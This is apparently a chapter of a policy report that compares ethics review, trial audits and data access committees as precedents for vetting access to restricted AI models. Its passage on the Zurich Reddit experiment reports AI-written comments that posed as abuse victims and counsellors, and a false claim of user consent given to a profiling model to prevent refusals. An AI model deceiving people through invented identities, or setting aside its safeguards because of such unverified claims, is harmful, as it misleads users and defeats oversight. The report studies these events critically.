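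For *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (2003), McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues surveyed the centres in a study of cystic fibrosis genetics, and 31 of 42 replied. Their boards rated the risk of the same study anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to the full committee. Fifteen required two or more consent forms, and at least one required four. Ten did not require assent, which is a child's own agreement to take part alongside a parent's permission. Requiring assent makes a real difference to a child's protection, whereas a fourth consent form may only add paperwork.

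Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) give the most detailed account of the burden of review in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. They sought approval for an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, which ten sites granted. Thirty-one required full review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

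Over 19 months, the researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approval process alone, or about 109 hours per site. Seventy-six percent of sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12% of sites, or about five, required any change to the study's procedures or substance. That is more than 900 staff hours for each site that required one, not counting the committees' own time. Twelve sites asked for provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

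Researchers who had spent 19 months seeking approvals were not neutral judges of which requests were pointless. An observational study also has fewer dangers for a committee to remove than a drug trial. Clearer wording can protect people too, if it helps them understand a risk they would otherwise have missed. Even so, it's hard to believe that the last thirty reviews of this study protected anyone enough to justify the work and delay.

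Repeated review was also a wasteful way to use many reviewers. Each committee decided only for its own site, unlike a panel whose members can each veto a whole project. If the committee that rejected the study had been right, its refusal would have protected patients at one clinic and left those at the other 42 exposed. A similar problem arises when companies apply separately to several AI developers. Each developer pays for a full review, and a refusal blocks the applicant only from that developer's models.

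Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, looked for all existing data on the costs of review and found 52 studies. They counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to participants' protection. The evidence showed that some burden exists but was too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. The one exception was multi-site research, where they judged that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. Since 2020 the health department has required a single committee for the multi-site studies it supports.

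Their definition makes the exception very narrow, because one must know that an hour of review protected nobody before calling it wasted. That is fairly easy to believe of the fortieth committee to read a protocol, but much harder to establish for the first.

### Whether anyone has measured protection

Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American review boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*. They concluded that data on the risks participants actually experience would help, and that people still needed to clarify what they expect review to achieve. Four years later, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues) found no controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or otherwise, among its 198 papers. Sixteen of the papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees'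 decisions, but none defined those terms in a way that others could measure.

Researchers had mostly studied what was easy to count. Administrative processes were a subject of 147 papers, while only seven studied research participants. One paper measured how many sheets of A4 paper a committee used. Only two papers followed anything over time. One of these traced projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978, and found that 43% had finished and 20% had been abandoned. As far as the review describes it, the study did not record what happened to the people in those projects.

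Federal inspections provide little evidence of how well boards protect participants. According to GAO, the FDA found problems serious enough for regulatory action in only 4% of its 1,599 board inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections found fault with the board's conduct in 52% of its routine inspections. The two agencies classify findings differently, but the office also inspects more thoroughly. Its teams examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while FDA inspectors look at up to three protocols. The most common problems in the FDA's letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which a board could fix without protecting participants any better.

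GAO gave several reasons why nobody has directly measured how well review protects participants. A committee is only one of several safeguards, along with the researcher, the sponsor and the institution, so its contribution is hard to isolate. People also disagree about how review is supposed to protect participants, and there is little money to study it. While revising the Common Rule, officials considered a central database of adverse events, which might have allowed comparisons between committees. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the measure would be valid.

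A trial that GAO describes shows why those doubts were reasonable. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites assigned premature babies to higher or lower levels of oxygen to see which would better prevent an eye disorder that can cause blindness. Babies on less oxygen had less eye disease but died significantly more often, and the result led the American Academy of Pediatrics to change its guidelines. Both levels were within the professional guidelines of the time, so doctors could properly have given either one to babies outside the trial, yet a database of deaths would have made the committees that approved it look bad. The government faulted the lead site's board for approving consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including death, a mistake that the number of deaths could not have revealed.

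The lack of outcome data doesn't show whether review works. Critics sometimes take it as a sign that review is a burdensome ritual, while board members have taken it as a sign of success. When the inspector general's staff asked board members how they knew their boards worked well, they almost always pointed to the absence of serious problems or complaints. But suppose 5 of every 1,000 approved studies seriously injure someone through a fault that a committee could have caught. Without review, the number might have been 50, or it might still have been 5, and the records of approved studies would look the same in both cases.

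The records of refused studies don't show whether review prevented harm either, because most of those studies are never run. Some of the benefit may also be missing from a committee's files, because a researcher who knows that a committee will read her protocol may remove a dangerous procedure before she submits it. The files also omit some of the harm, such as the harm to patients who would have benefited from a treatment if approval had not delayed the trial.

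The APS Observer article's proposed experiment, which would leave half the applications unreviewed, could distinguish between these possibilities, but it would have to be enormous to detect an effect on rare harms. Suppose 1 study in 1,000 would cause a serious, preventable injury without review, and review halves that rate. The experiment would then need about 47,000 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mount Sinai received 98 new studies in December 2024. At that rate, one medical school would need about 80 years to supply enough studies.

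GAO therefore listed more practical substitutes, including having other boards audit a board's meetings, testing boards with mock protocols that contain ethical problems, and surveying participants. As of January 2023 hardly anyone had studied or adopted them. Mock protocols would also work for AI developers, much like the dummy applications suggested earlier, but participant surveys would not, because the people whom a misused model might harm have usually never heard of the applicant. GAO recommended that the health department bring interested parties together to choose and adopt measures, and the department agreed. Federal bodies had been making similar recommendations since the late 1990s.

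### Reviewer hours for an AI scheme

If 10,000 people applied to an AI developer in a year, as in the earlier example, and a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each application, the reading would take 5,000 hours. That would require three to four full-time reviewers, each reading for 1,500 hours a year. At one or two minutes per application, the pace GAO reported in 1996, one person could finish in one to three months. If approved users also submitted changes of use at the rate VCU's researchers submit changes, and each took ten minutes to review, reviewers would need about 6,000 more hours.

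At $150 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost $750,000. If half an hour is enough to achieve the detection rates assumed earlier, review would stop 2.6 of the 10 dangerous applicants, at roughly $290,000 each. A large developer could easily afford that, and could afford to double the time to an hour. Using the second half-hour to study each declared use more closely would add very little, as in the earlier example. If reviewers instead used it to telephone employers and certification bodies, and this raised the detection of false declarations from 10% to 20%, review would stop 3.4 of the 10.

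## Audits: approved plans compared with what researchers did

A phone call can expose an invented employer, but finding out what a genuine applicant did after approval requires comparing the approved plan with the work itself. Much of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which produce a dated protocol, usually an entry in a public registry and often a journal article. Auditors can compare these documents with each other. They can also read the patients' records at the hospital, which takes longer and turns up different problems.

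### Plans and publications

A trial protocol lists the outcomes, which are the measurements the researchers will use to judge a treatment. The most important is the primary outcome. Suppose researchers testing a blood pressure drug plan in their protocol to count strokes over three years, but in their article they report blood pressure after six months and never mention strokes. They have departed from their plan, and readers won't know unless they look up the protocol.

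*A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes a 2004 study in which Chan and colleagues checked the protocols of 102 trials against 122 reports published by May 2003. The ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* reports that researchers have found selective reporting of the primary outcome in as many as 62% of published trials. Selective reporting here means changing, downgrading or omitting the planned outcome, or introducing a new one. Most comparisons have found less, and in a 2015 review of 27 such studies, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%.

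Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) cite that review in *COMPare*, a project that checked every trial published by five leading medical journals during six weeks of late 2015. The team compared each of the 67 trials with a protocol from before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without labelling them as new.

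Leaving out one secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count toward the 87%, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether. The COMPare team counted a change as correct reporting if the article declared it, because researchers often have valid reasons for changing an outcome. The team added two outcomes to its own plan and declared both. Most of the trial articles could have avoided criticism by doing the same, but they declared only about 14% of their new outcomes.

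Changing which outcome a trial reports departs from the plan but seldom endangers participants. The patients in the blood pressure trial took the same pills whichever result the researchers published. Harm may come later, if doctors prescribe a drug that looks better than it is or if the missing outcome was a side effect. The nearest equivalent in AI access might be a vaccine company that used a model exactly as it had declared and then published only its successes. That would be bad science, but someone checking for weapons work could ignore it.

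Documents are also a poor guide to motive, which the COMPare team didn't try to judge. Some omissions may not have been the researchers' choice, since the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Others were probably oversights. But carelessness alone should affect welcome and unwelcome results equally, and four studies covered by *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* found that statistically significant outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully reported. At those ratios, researchers who fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes would fully report 69% to 82% of their significant ones. Some may sincerely have thought that a null result wasn't worth the space. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, calls selective reporting a systemic problem in all types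 of trials, including those with no commercial input.

Comparing the documents took COMPare one to seven hours per trial. In the earlier example, an AI developer approves about 9,500 of 10,000 applicants, so auditing each of them once at that pace would occupy 6 to 44 people for a year. COMPare's findings also had little effect. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals rejected every letter.

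COMPare started from published articles, so it missed unpublished trials. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) followed 326 trials from protocols that committees in Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada had approved in 2012. Researchers never registered 6% of these trials and stopped 30% early, a category that included trials that recruited less than 90% of their planned participants. After ten years, 21% had no journal article. A follow-up, *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates among 347 trials approved in 2016. Of these, 6% were unregistered, 31% were stopped early and 20.5% had no public results after eight and a half years.

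Researchers often stop trials early because of bad luck, and sometimes because it is the right thing to do. Of the 108 trials stopped early in the 2016 group, 49 ended because of poor recruitment and six because the treatment was doing harm. An auditor who treated every departure from the plan as misconduct would penalise some researchers for protecting their patients.

The more troubling group is the 18 trials from 2016 (5%) that researchers neither registered nor published. The public had almost no way to know about them, and Speich and colleagues could count them only because committees had kept the protocols. A list of approved work is therefore useful for follow-up even if nobody read the plans very well, and AI developers have such a list too. They could also learn from the trials that stopped early. If three in ten approved AI projects ended early, their users would still have access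 to a restricted model after the purpose that justified it had ended, unless the developer had set an expiry date.

### Inspections of trial sites

An FDA inspector typically spends several days at a trial site. The inspector checks that the researchers followed the protocol, obtained consent and had a committee's approval, and may compare a doctor's notes with the data the doctor sent to the trial's sponsor. The agency then puts the inspection in one of three classes: no substantial violations, violations that don't require a sanction, and violations serious enough for regulatory action. In fiscal year 2013, about 2% of 644 site inspections (roughly 13) fell into the most serious class.

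Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, collected documents on 421 inspections that the FDA had put in its worst class between 1998 and 2013. The FDA had blacked out so much that he could link specific violations to only 57 published trials. Inspectors had found protocol violations in 42 of them, poor records in 35, failures of safety, consent or oversight in 30, and false information in 22. All 57 trials had at least one inspection in the worst class, so the share with protocol violations, about three quarters, can't be generalized to all trials.

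Even in this group, the violations varied greatly in seriousness. Some researchers delegated tasks to unauthorised staff. One doctor apparently undid the random assignment of treatments in her trial so that she could choose what her own patients received. The FDA alleged that at another site, none of the people enrolled met the entry criteria and the researcher fabricated chest X-rays.

The worst case was in a trial of two chemotherapy regimens. A researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's impaired kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher pleaded guilty to fraud and criminally negligent homicide and went to prison for 71 months. A committee could not have caught this by reading the protocol more carefully, because the false results were for one patient in a trial that was already running.

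Comparing the protocol with the article would rarely have exposed such problems either, because only three of the 78 articles from Seife's 57 trials mentioned them. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had finished at least six months before publication. One article reported that all the patients in a stem cell trial had noticed major improvements in the treated leg, but according to an FDA document, one patient had a foot amputated two weeks after treatment. Comparing documents can therefore easily miss the few terrible departures, even though it finds many small ones. An AI developer that audits its users by asking them for progress reports would have the same problem.

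The FDA inspects several hundred sites a year, and its inspectors depend heavily on records that the researchers keep, so they may miss careful forgery. The 2% rate is better read as the share of inspected sites where inspectors found serious problems, and the share that had them may be higher.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone whose mind is changed awards the successful reply a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there to measure how persuasive language models are. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not tell its members or moderators that they were posting them.

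An ethics committee had seen the project in advance. In April 2024, according to the university's account in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences' committee received an application to study whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One of the four proposed studies would use conversational agents in online forums, including Reddit's. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

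So the reviewers spotted the main problem about seven months before the experiment began. But their assessments were only recommendations, which the researchers were free to ignore. A US committee acting under the Common Rule could have withheld approval until the researchers changed the plan. Ethics review failed in the Zurich case, as is often said, but not because the reviewers missed a risk in the declared plan.

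*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft paper, reports that they posted three kinds of AI-written comments under 1,061 posts. The models wrote generic comments from the post alone. For personalised comments, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. Discarding posts that had since been deleted left 478. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human comments. Profiling strangers was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it made no clear difference to how often comments won deltas.

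The draft reports that the university's ethics committee approved the study. It doesn't mention the forum's ban on AI comments or the committee's advice to follow the rules.

The forum's moderators also allege that the researchers changed the plan after review. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Mods Accuse AI Researchers Of Impersonating Sexual Assault Victims* quotes them as saying that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, repeats this as fact. The press statements from the researchers' university confirm the committee's advice but don't address the alleged switch. If the moderators are right, the researchers skipped the step that an American committee would call an amendment.

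Nobody seems to have foreseen that the AI would adopt false identities in its comments, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that if she had been on the committee, she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards. But she might not have predicted that the AI would pretend to be a therapist or an abuse victim. The researchers were better placed than any committee to stop this, because they read every comment and could have rejected these.

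Another false statement is directly relevant to AI access because the researchers made it to an AI model. 404 Media printed their instructions to the model that profiled users. In them, the researchers told the model that these users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and the claim was presumably meant to keep the model from refusing. Two of the models that wrote the comments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, normally run on services where the provider can log requests. The third, Llama 3.1, is a model that anyone can download and run privately.

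The deception came to light mainly because the researchers revealed it to the moderators, in what they called a disclosure step of the study. According to a magazine article reposted by the AI Incident Database, more than a month of argument followed before the moderators told the forum on April 26, 2025. According to the draft, members never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, but its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, since Reddit could have recognised fake accounts without knowing who ran them.

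The researchers said in a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also pointed out that forum members ask for arguments against their views. Their argument against disclosure is partly convincing, because people who know they are arguing with a machine may well respond differently. It is a much weaker reason for not asking the moderators, who say they would have refused. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving live users. That design was safer, but it couldn't show how unsuspecting people respond in a real argument.

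The sanctions were fairly light. A university official told Retraction Watch that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights were important. After the outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

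It is also unsettled who was responsible for the experiment. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, with no Zurich researchers or students involved, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. That seems inconsistent with the formal warning. It also shows a weakness in any approval that depends on an employer, because the committee reviewed a university member's project, but the university no longer considered the project its own by the time it started. An AI developer that approves someone as a company's employee should therefore find out when that person leaves.

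### Drift, error and deception

The table sorts the main departures by kind and gives the contribution that prior review made in each case.

| Departure | Kind | What prior review contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial articles silently omit or add outcomes | Error or drift, with some deliberate selection | A baseline, where the plan was public and specific |
| A researcher falsifies a patient's test results | Deception after approval | A standard for inspectors to apply, but no protection for the patient |
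| Zurich researchers personalise their comments (alleged) | Drift | A baseline that let the moderators identify the change |
| Zurich researchers break the forum's rules | Knowing disregard of advice | A warning that the committee couldn't enforce |
| Zurich instructions claim that users consented | Deception of an AI model | Nothing |

The researcher's known lies in the chemotherapy trial came after approval, so the case is more like hidden drift from the approved plan than a deceptive application. To catch a researcher like this, an auditor needs records that the researcher can't rewrite.

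The Zurich researchers are also hard to classify, because the public statements don't show when they decided to break the forum's rules. If they had already decided in April 2024, the committee might have found out by asking whether the moderators had agreed and requesting a copy of their reply. If they decided later, the committee could have found out only by checking again before the experiment began.

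### From trials to AI use

The departure rates in trials shouldn't be applied directly to AI. Even a conscientious researcher will probably depart from a trial protocol somewhere, because it contains dozens of specific commitments. An audit of AI users could find very few departures simply because a declaration such as "vaccine research" contains only one.

If plans are declared in detail, an audit could flag too many harmless departures to investigate. If the 9,500 approved users departed from their plans as often as the COMPare trials did, the audit would flag more than 8,000 of them. About seven of those would have been dangerous from the start, and the rest would be harmless except for any who had since drifted into harmful use. If auditors instead set a threshold that flagged 2% of users, the share of FDA inspections that fell into the worst class, they would have about 190 cases, which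 a small team could investigate. Whether those cases included the dangerous users would depend on how well the developer had decided in advance which departures matter.

Trials may understate how much AI users drift from approved plans, because trial researchers know that an inspector could arrive or a rival could check the registry. People who expect no audit have less reason to keep to the plan. But many departures in trials come from problems that AI users mostly don't have, such as patients failing to enrol. None of these studies recorded when the departures happened, so they don't provide a measured rate to replace the 2% monthly drift assumed in the earlier calculation.

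Developers have better records than most of these auditors had. COMPare had to rely on the researchers' own articles, and the FDA on files the researchers kept. A log of requests to a hosted model is made at the time of use, and the user can't edit it later. But the user still writes the requests, and can put false claims in them. A reviewer reading the Zurich instructions in such a log would have seen a study with consenting participants, and would have had to ask the people on Reddit to learn that this was false.

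## Data access committees: approving a purpose before releasing a resource

Data access committees decide whether to release a sensitive dataset by reading the applicant's stated purpose. The applicant describes one study, but approval gives her files that could be used for hundreds. Once she has them, she can run a different analysis, lend the files to a colleague or keep them after the project ends. Someone who gets a restricted AI model for vaccine research can just as easily ask it about something else the next day. Data access is therefore a closer precedent for AI than a clinical trial, where approval of the protocol is of little use for anything but the study it describes.

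The harms that data access committees consider are less similar to those of AI use. A committee mainly protects the people whose records are in the dataset from loss of privacy or uses they never agreed to, so its members get little practice at imagining how anyone else could be hurt.

### A request to dbGaP

NIH, the US health research agency, runs the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which stores people's genetic data along with their health information. Suppose a cardiologist wants to look for gene variants that cause irregular heartbeat, and dbGaP has a dataset from patients who consented only to heart disease research.

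When a hospital supplies a dataset, it certifies which uses the patients' consent allows. Some datasets are open to general research, while others are restricted to one disease or to non-profit work. A cardiologist who wants to use a dataset writes a research use statement and names an IT director who can vouch for her institution's computer security. According to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, her request goes first to her institution's signing official, who can legally bind the institution, and then to a data access committee at NIH. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* explains that the committee bases its decision on the limits attached to the dataset. If the dataset is restricted to heart disease, a study of heart rhythm fits those limits but a study of alcoholism does not, however valuable it is.

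The cardiologist and her institution also agree to use the data only for the approved purpose and to report any violation within 24 hours of identifying it. She can then download the files. Approval lasts one year, according to Bio-IT World's *New NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy Straddles a Fine Line* (2014). To renew it, she reports on her progress. If she doesn't renew, she closes the project and destroys the data. If she wants to study something else, she must first submit a revised statement.

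The committee answers a narrower question than an AI developer does. It compares what the researcher proposes with what the patients permitted. An AI developer has no consent form to compare an application with, and must work out for itself which uses are dangerous.

### Requests, approvals and violations

For an early group of six dbGaP studies, NIH received 945 project requests through 2011 and approved 749 of them (79%). The median time to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* later listed nearly 21,000 approved requests across the whole database, from more than 3,300 investigators, with 27 reported violations. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* listed 42,292 approved requests and 38 violations (0.1%) as of July 1, 2018.

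NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes all 38. The table groups them by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| NIH's software or processing released the wrong data or recorded the wrong decision | 8 |
| The data had errors when suppliers submitted them | 7 |
| An approved user did research beyond the approved purpose | 7 |
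| An approved user shared, stored or moved data improperly | 6 |
| Somebody published, presented or submitted results too early | 5 |
| A committee approved a request by mistake or missed a required check | 4 |
| An approved user's institution had weak computer security | 1 |

Only seven cases, or about one in every 6,000 approvals, involved research that the user hadn't declared. In two of them, the research also conflicted with the limits on the data. NIH suspended those two users for six months and the other five for three months. It also imposed six-month suspensions for publishing before an embargo ended, which broke a promise to other scientists but did no harm to patients.

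The summary records who noticed the problem in ten of the 38 cases. Data suppliers noticed three, and users or their staff revealed five, one when a trainee asked NIH how to credit a dataset in an abstract that should not yet have been submitted. NIH found the other two, both involving files it was distributing itself. Of the seven cases of undeclared research, the summary explains the discovery of only one, which the researcher reported.

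The 0.1% therefore includes only violations that somebody noticed, and the true rate is probably far higher. Nearly 8% of the NIH-funded scientists in the 2002 survey admitted circumventing minor rules on human subjects. That is different conduct, but scientists who circumvent one set of rules so often are unlikely to follow another almost perfectly. The six early studies had eight incidents, about 1.1% of approved projects, although NIH may have counted projects and incidents differently for those studies.

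In one case, a committee refused a request, but a software bug recorded the refusal as an approval and the applicant downloaded the data. An AI developer with excellent reviewers could have the same failure, so it should test whether applicants it has refused can reach the model.

### Matching purposes to permissions by computer

Comparing a purpose with a list of permitted purposes is fairly mechanical, and the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to automate it. Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, 2021) tested the system on datasets from the institute's repository. They could express 118 of 123 data use limits and all 52 research proposals in a standard vocabulary. The software's decisions then matched the human committee's in every case.

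Matching 52 times out of 52 is much better agreement than ethics committees achieved with each other, but it is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7%. The committee is also an imperfect standard, since two of the dbGaP violations were requests that a committee approved by mistake.

The Data Use Ontology, which an international body for genomics standards approved in 2019, is a vocabulary that arranges permitted uses of data in a hierarchy. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* gives an example in which health and medical research is a subclass of a broader category. A request for medical research therefore matches a dataset open to the broader category, but a request for anything broader doesn't match a dataset limited to medical research. To compare a request with a dataset's permitted uses, the software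 only has to check where their codes sit in the hierarchy.

*Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* explains that this works only if the dataset's limits and the researcher's request use the same vocabulary. If the cardiologist wrote that she would "explore the biology of cardiac risk", somebody would have to decide whether that meant heart disease research before the software could compare her request with the dataset's limits. In DUOS, researchers choose the codes for their own requests, so a dishonest researcher can falsely declare a purpose that matches those limits, and the software will approve the request even when it is working correctly.

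An honest declaration could also be a problem for AI. A laboratory director who wants to know which mutations let a virus escape antibodies would truthfully choose the code for vaccine research, which would surely be on a list of permitted purposes, but that code leaves out the detail that makes the request dangerous. A developer could add a code for predicting immune escape, but only after somebody had thought of that danger. Automated matching could therefore make the review of AI uses faster and more consistent while leaving s, the detection of danger in a true declaration, very low for any new danger.

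Coded declarations may be more useful after access is approved. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a survey of data access committee members in which 86% named record keeping and auditability as benefits of using software, and 63% named shorter processing times. A developer could compare a user's coded purpose with the topics of the user's requests much more easily than it could interpret a prose description.

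### Kogan's Facebook app

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a Facebook app to gather data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He gave British MPs his account of what he had declared (Kogan, 2018, *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*).

He first built the app for academic studies. Its terms said he would use the data for academic purposes, and he says the university's ethics committee approved the research. Between 5,000 and 15,000 people logged in. In June 2014, a company he had set up with a colleague agreed to supply SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, with demographic and personality data on people in 11 US states. Before collecting the data, the company renamed the app and deleted the references to academic use. The new terms let the company sell users' data and use them "for any purpose".

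| Audience | Declared use | Response |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics committee, for the original app | Academic research | Approved, according to Kogan |
| People who took the 2014 survey | Almost anything, including sale | Took part, for three to four dollars each |
| Their Facebook friends | Nothing | No chance to respond |
| Facebook's app review, May 2014 | A request for extended access to user data | Refused |
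| University ethics committee, 2015 | A new research proposal | Refused |

Friends of the survey participants were by far the largest group whose data the app collected. Between 200,000 and 300,000 people took the survey, but the app collected the data of some 87 million, according to *Scientist in Facebook data scandal says being scapegoated* (2018). That is roughly 300 to 400 people for each participant. In *Professor defends role in Cambridge Analytica data scandal* (2018), Kogan says that any developer could collect friends' data at the time and that tens of thousands of apps did something similar.

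Facebook was already tightening these rules. In spring 2014 it began to review apps that wanted more than basic data, and in May it refused the request from Kogan's app. The refusal was sensible, but it applied only to future access. Existing apps could keep their old access for about a year, and Kogan's company used it to gather its data that summer.

The university's refusal came even later. Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament* describes correspondence showing that the ethics committee rejected a proposal from Kogan in 2015 because Facebook's approach to consent fell far below the committee's standards. Kogan's company had already delivered the first data to SCL in late 2014. An earlier refusal might not have stopped the delivery, because the company was outside the university. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’*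 (2018) reports criticism that Cambridge had disclaimed responsibility for Kogan's conduct. The case did not settle how far a university is responsible for its academics' businesses.

The student newspaper Varsity reports that Kogan has sued Facebook for defamation over its claim that he misled the company about how he would use the data. By his own account, his project changed from academic in 2013 to commercial by June 2014. He also says that Facebook's login page linked to the new terms. If so, Facebook could have found the change by comparing the old terms with the new ones, without having to detect a lie.

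Kogan told MPs that the personality scores were less accurate than assuming everybody was average. He had an interest in playing down the harm, but if he was right, the data may have been of little use for influencing voters. Copies or results still went to another company, Kogan's university laboratory and colleagues in Toronto, as well as SCL. Kogan's company told the other company to destroy its copy, but Kogan doesn't say whether it did.

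### UK Biobank data for sale

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. It shares the data, without names or addresses, with researchers around the world for health research in the public interest. A report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026) describes checks at least as thorough as those for most AI programmes. Staff check each institution's record of health research and each researcher's background, and screen everybody against sanctions lists. Ethicists review the applications. Institutions sign a contract that forbids sharing the data, report every year, and must explain any publication that doesn't match the approved project.

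On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity looked through more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records, including one that described records on all 500,000 people.

The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on its approved project had used a colleague's login to export the data later listed for sale. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The source of the other listing is still unclear, because a screenshot pointed to one approved project and the dataset to another. UK Biobank can't independently verify what the hospitals said. But if the two accounts are true, even a perfect reviewer would have approved these projects, because the declared uses were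 genuine and the people who broke the rules were not named in the applications.

Since 2024, most researchers had been able to use the data only on UK Biobank's online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether a results file really contained results. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered participants' records and exported them as results files. It was already buying an automated system to check such files. Checking them by hand would have needed more than 80 staff.

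UK Biobank told participants that the listings were "a clear breach of the contract". It said that researchers had to pass a rigorous review and that their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure. The oversight committee, by contrast, apologised in its report for not policing researchers' use of the data quickly enough. It made nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team and a review of the access process. Alibaba removed the three listings, and UK Biobank banned the institutions behind them. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but a contractor working for it obtained an extract connected with one listing, so at least one seller evidently had data to supply.

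Critics think the problem is older and larger. medConfidential (2026), a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, says UK Biobank has lost control of its dataset and has to rely on legal takedown requests. The Next Web reports that a March investigation found the data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of these leaks were probably careless, because journals often require researchers to publish their code and some researchers upload participants' data along with it.

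Some volunteers object to the approvals themselves. Press reports about researchers in China using the data led 166 people to withdraw. Later, 158 people had confirmed their withdrawal over the attempted sale by May 22, and another 109 were undecided.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the incident that oversight has to continue after access is granted, and that technical safeguards need an institution accountable for how people use the data. They want this to complement the initial review, which seems right, because vetting presumably kept out some unsuitable institutions but could not stop one researcher from sharing a password with another.

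### Recalling data and cutting off access

UK Biobank began shutting down its platform at 10:45 a.m. on April 23, and by 12:15 it was emailing 28,582 researchers to say they had lost access. The shutdown worked at once, but it was hard on honest users, whose analyses stopped midway and who worried about thesis deadlines. UK Biobank's reopening plan, *UKB-RAP*, offered access in phases from September, with no downloads at first and only for researchers who had met their obligations. The reopening was still under way in December.

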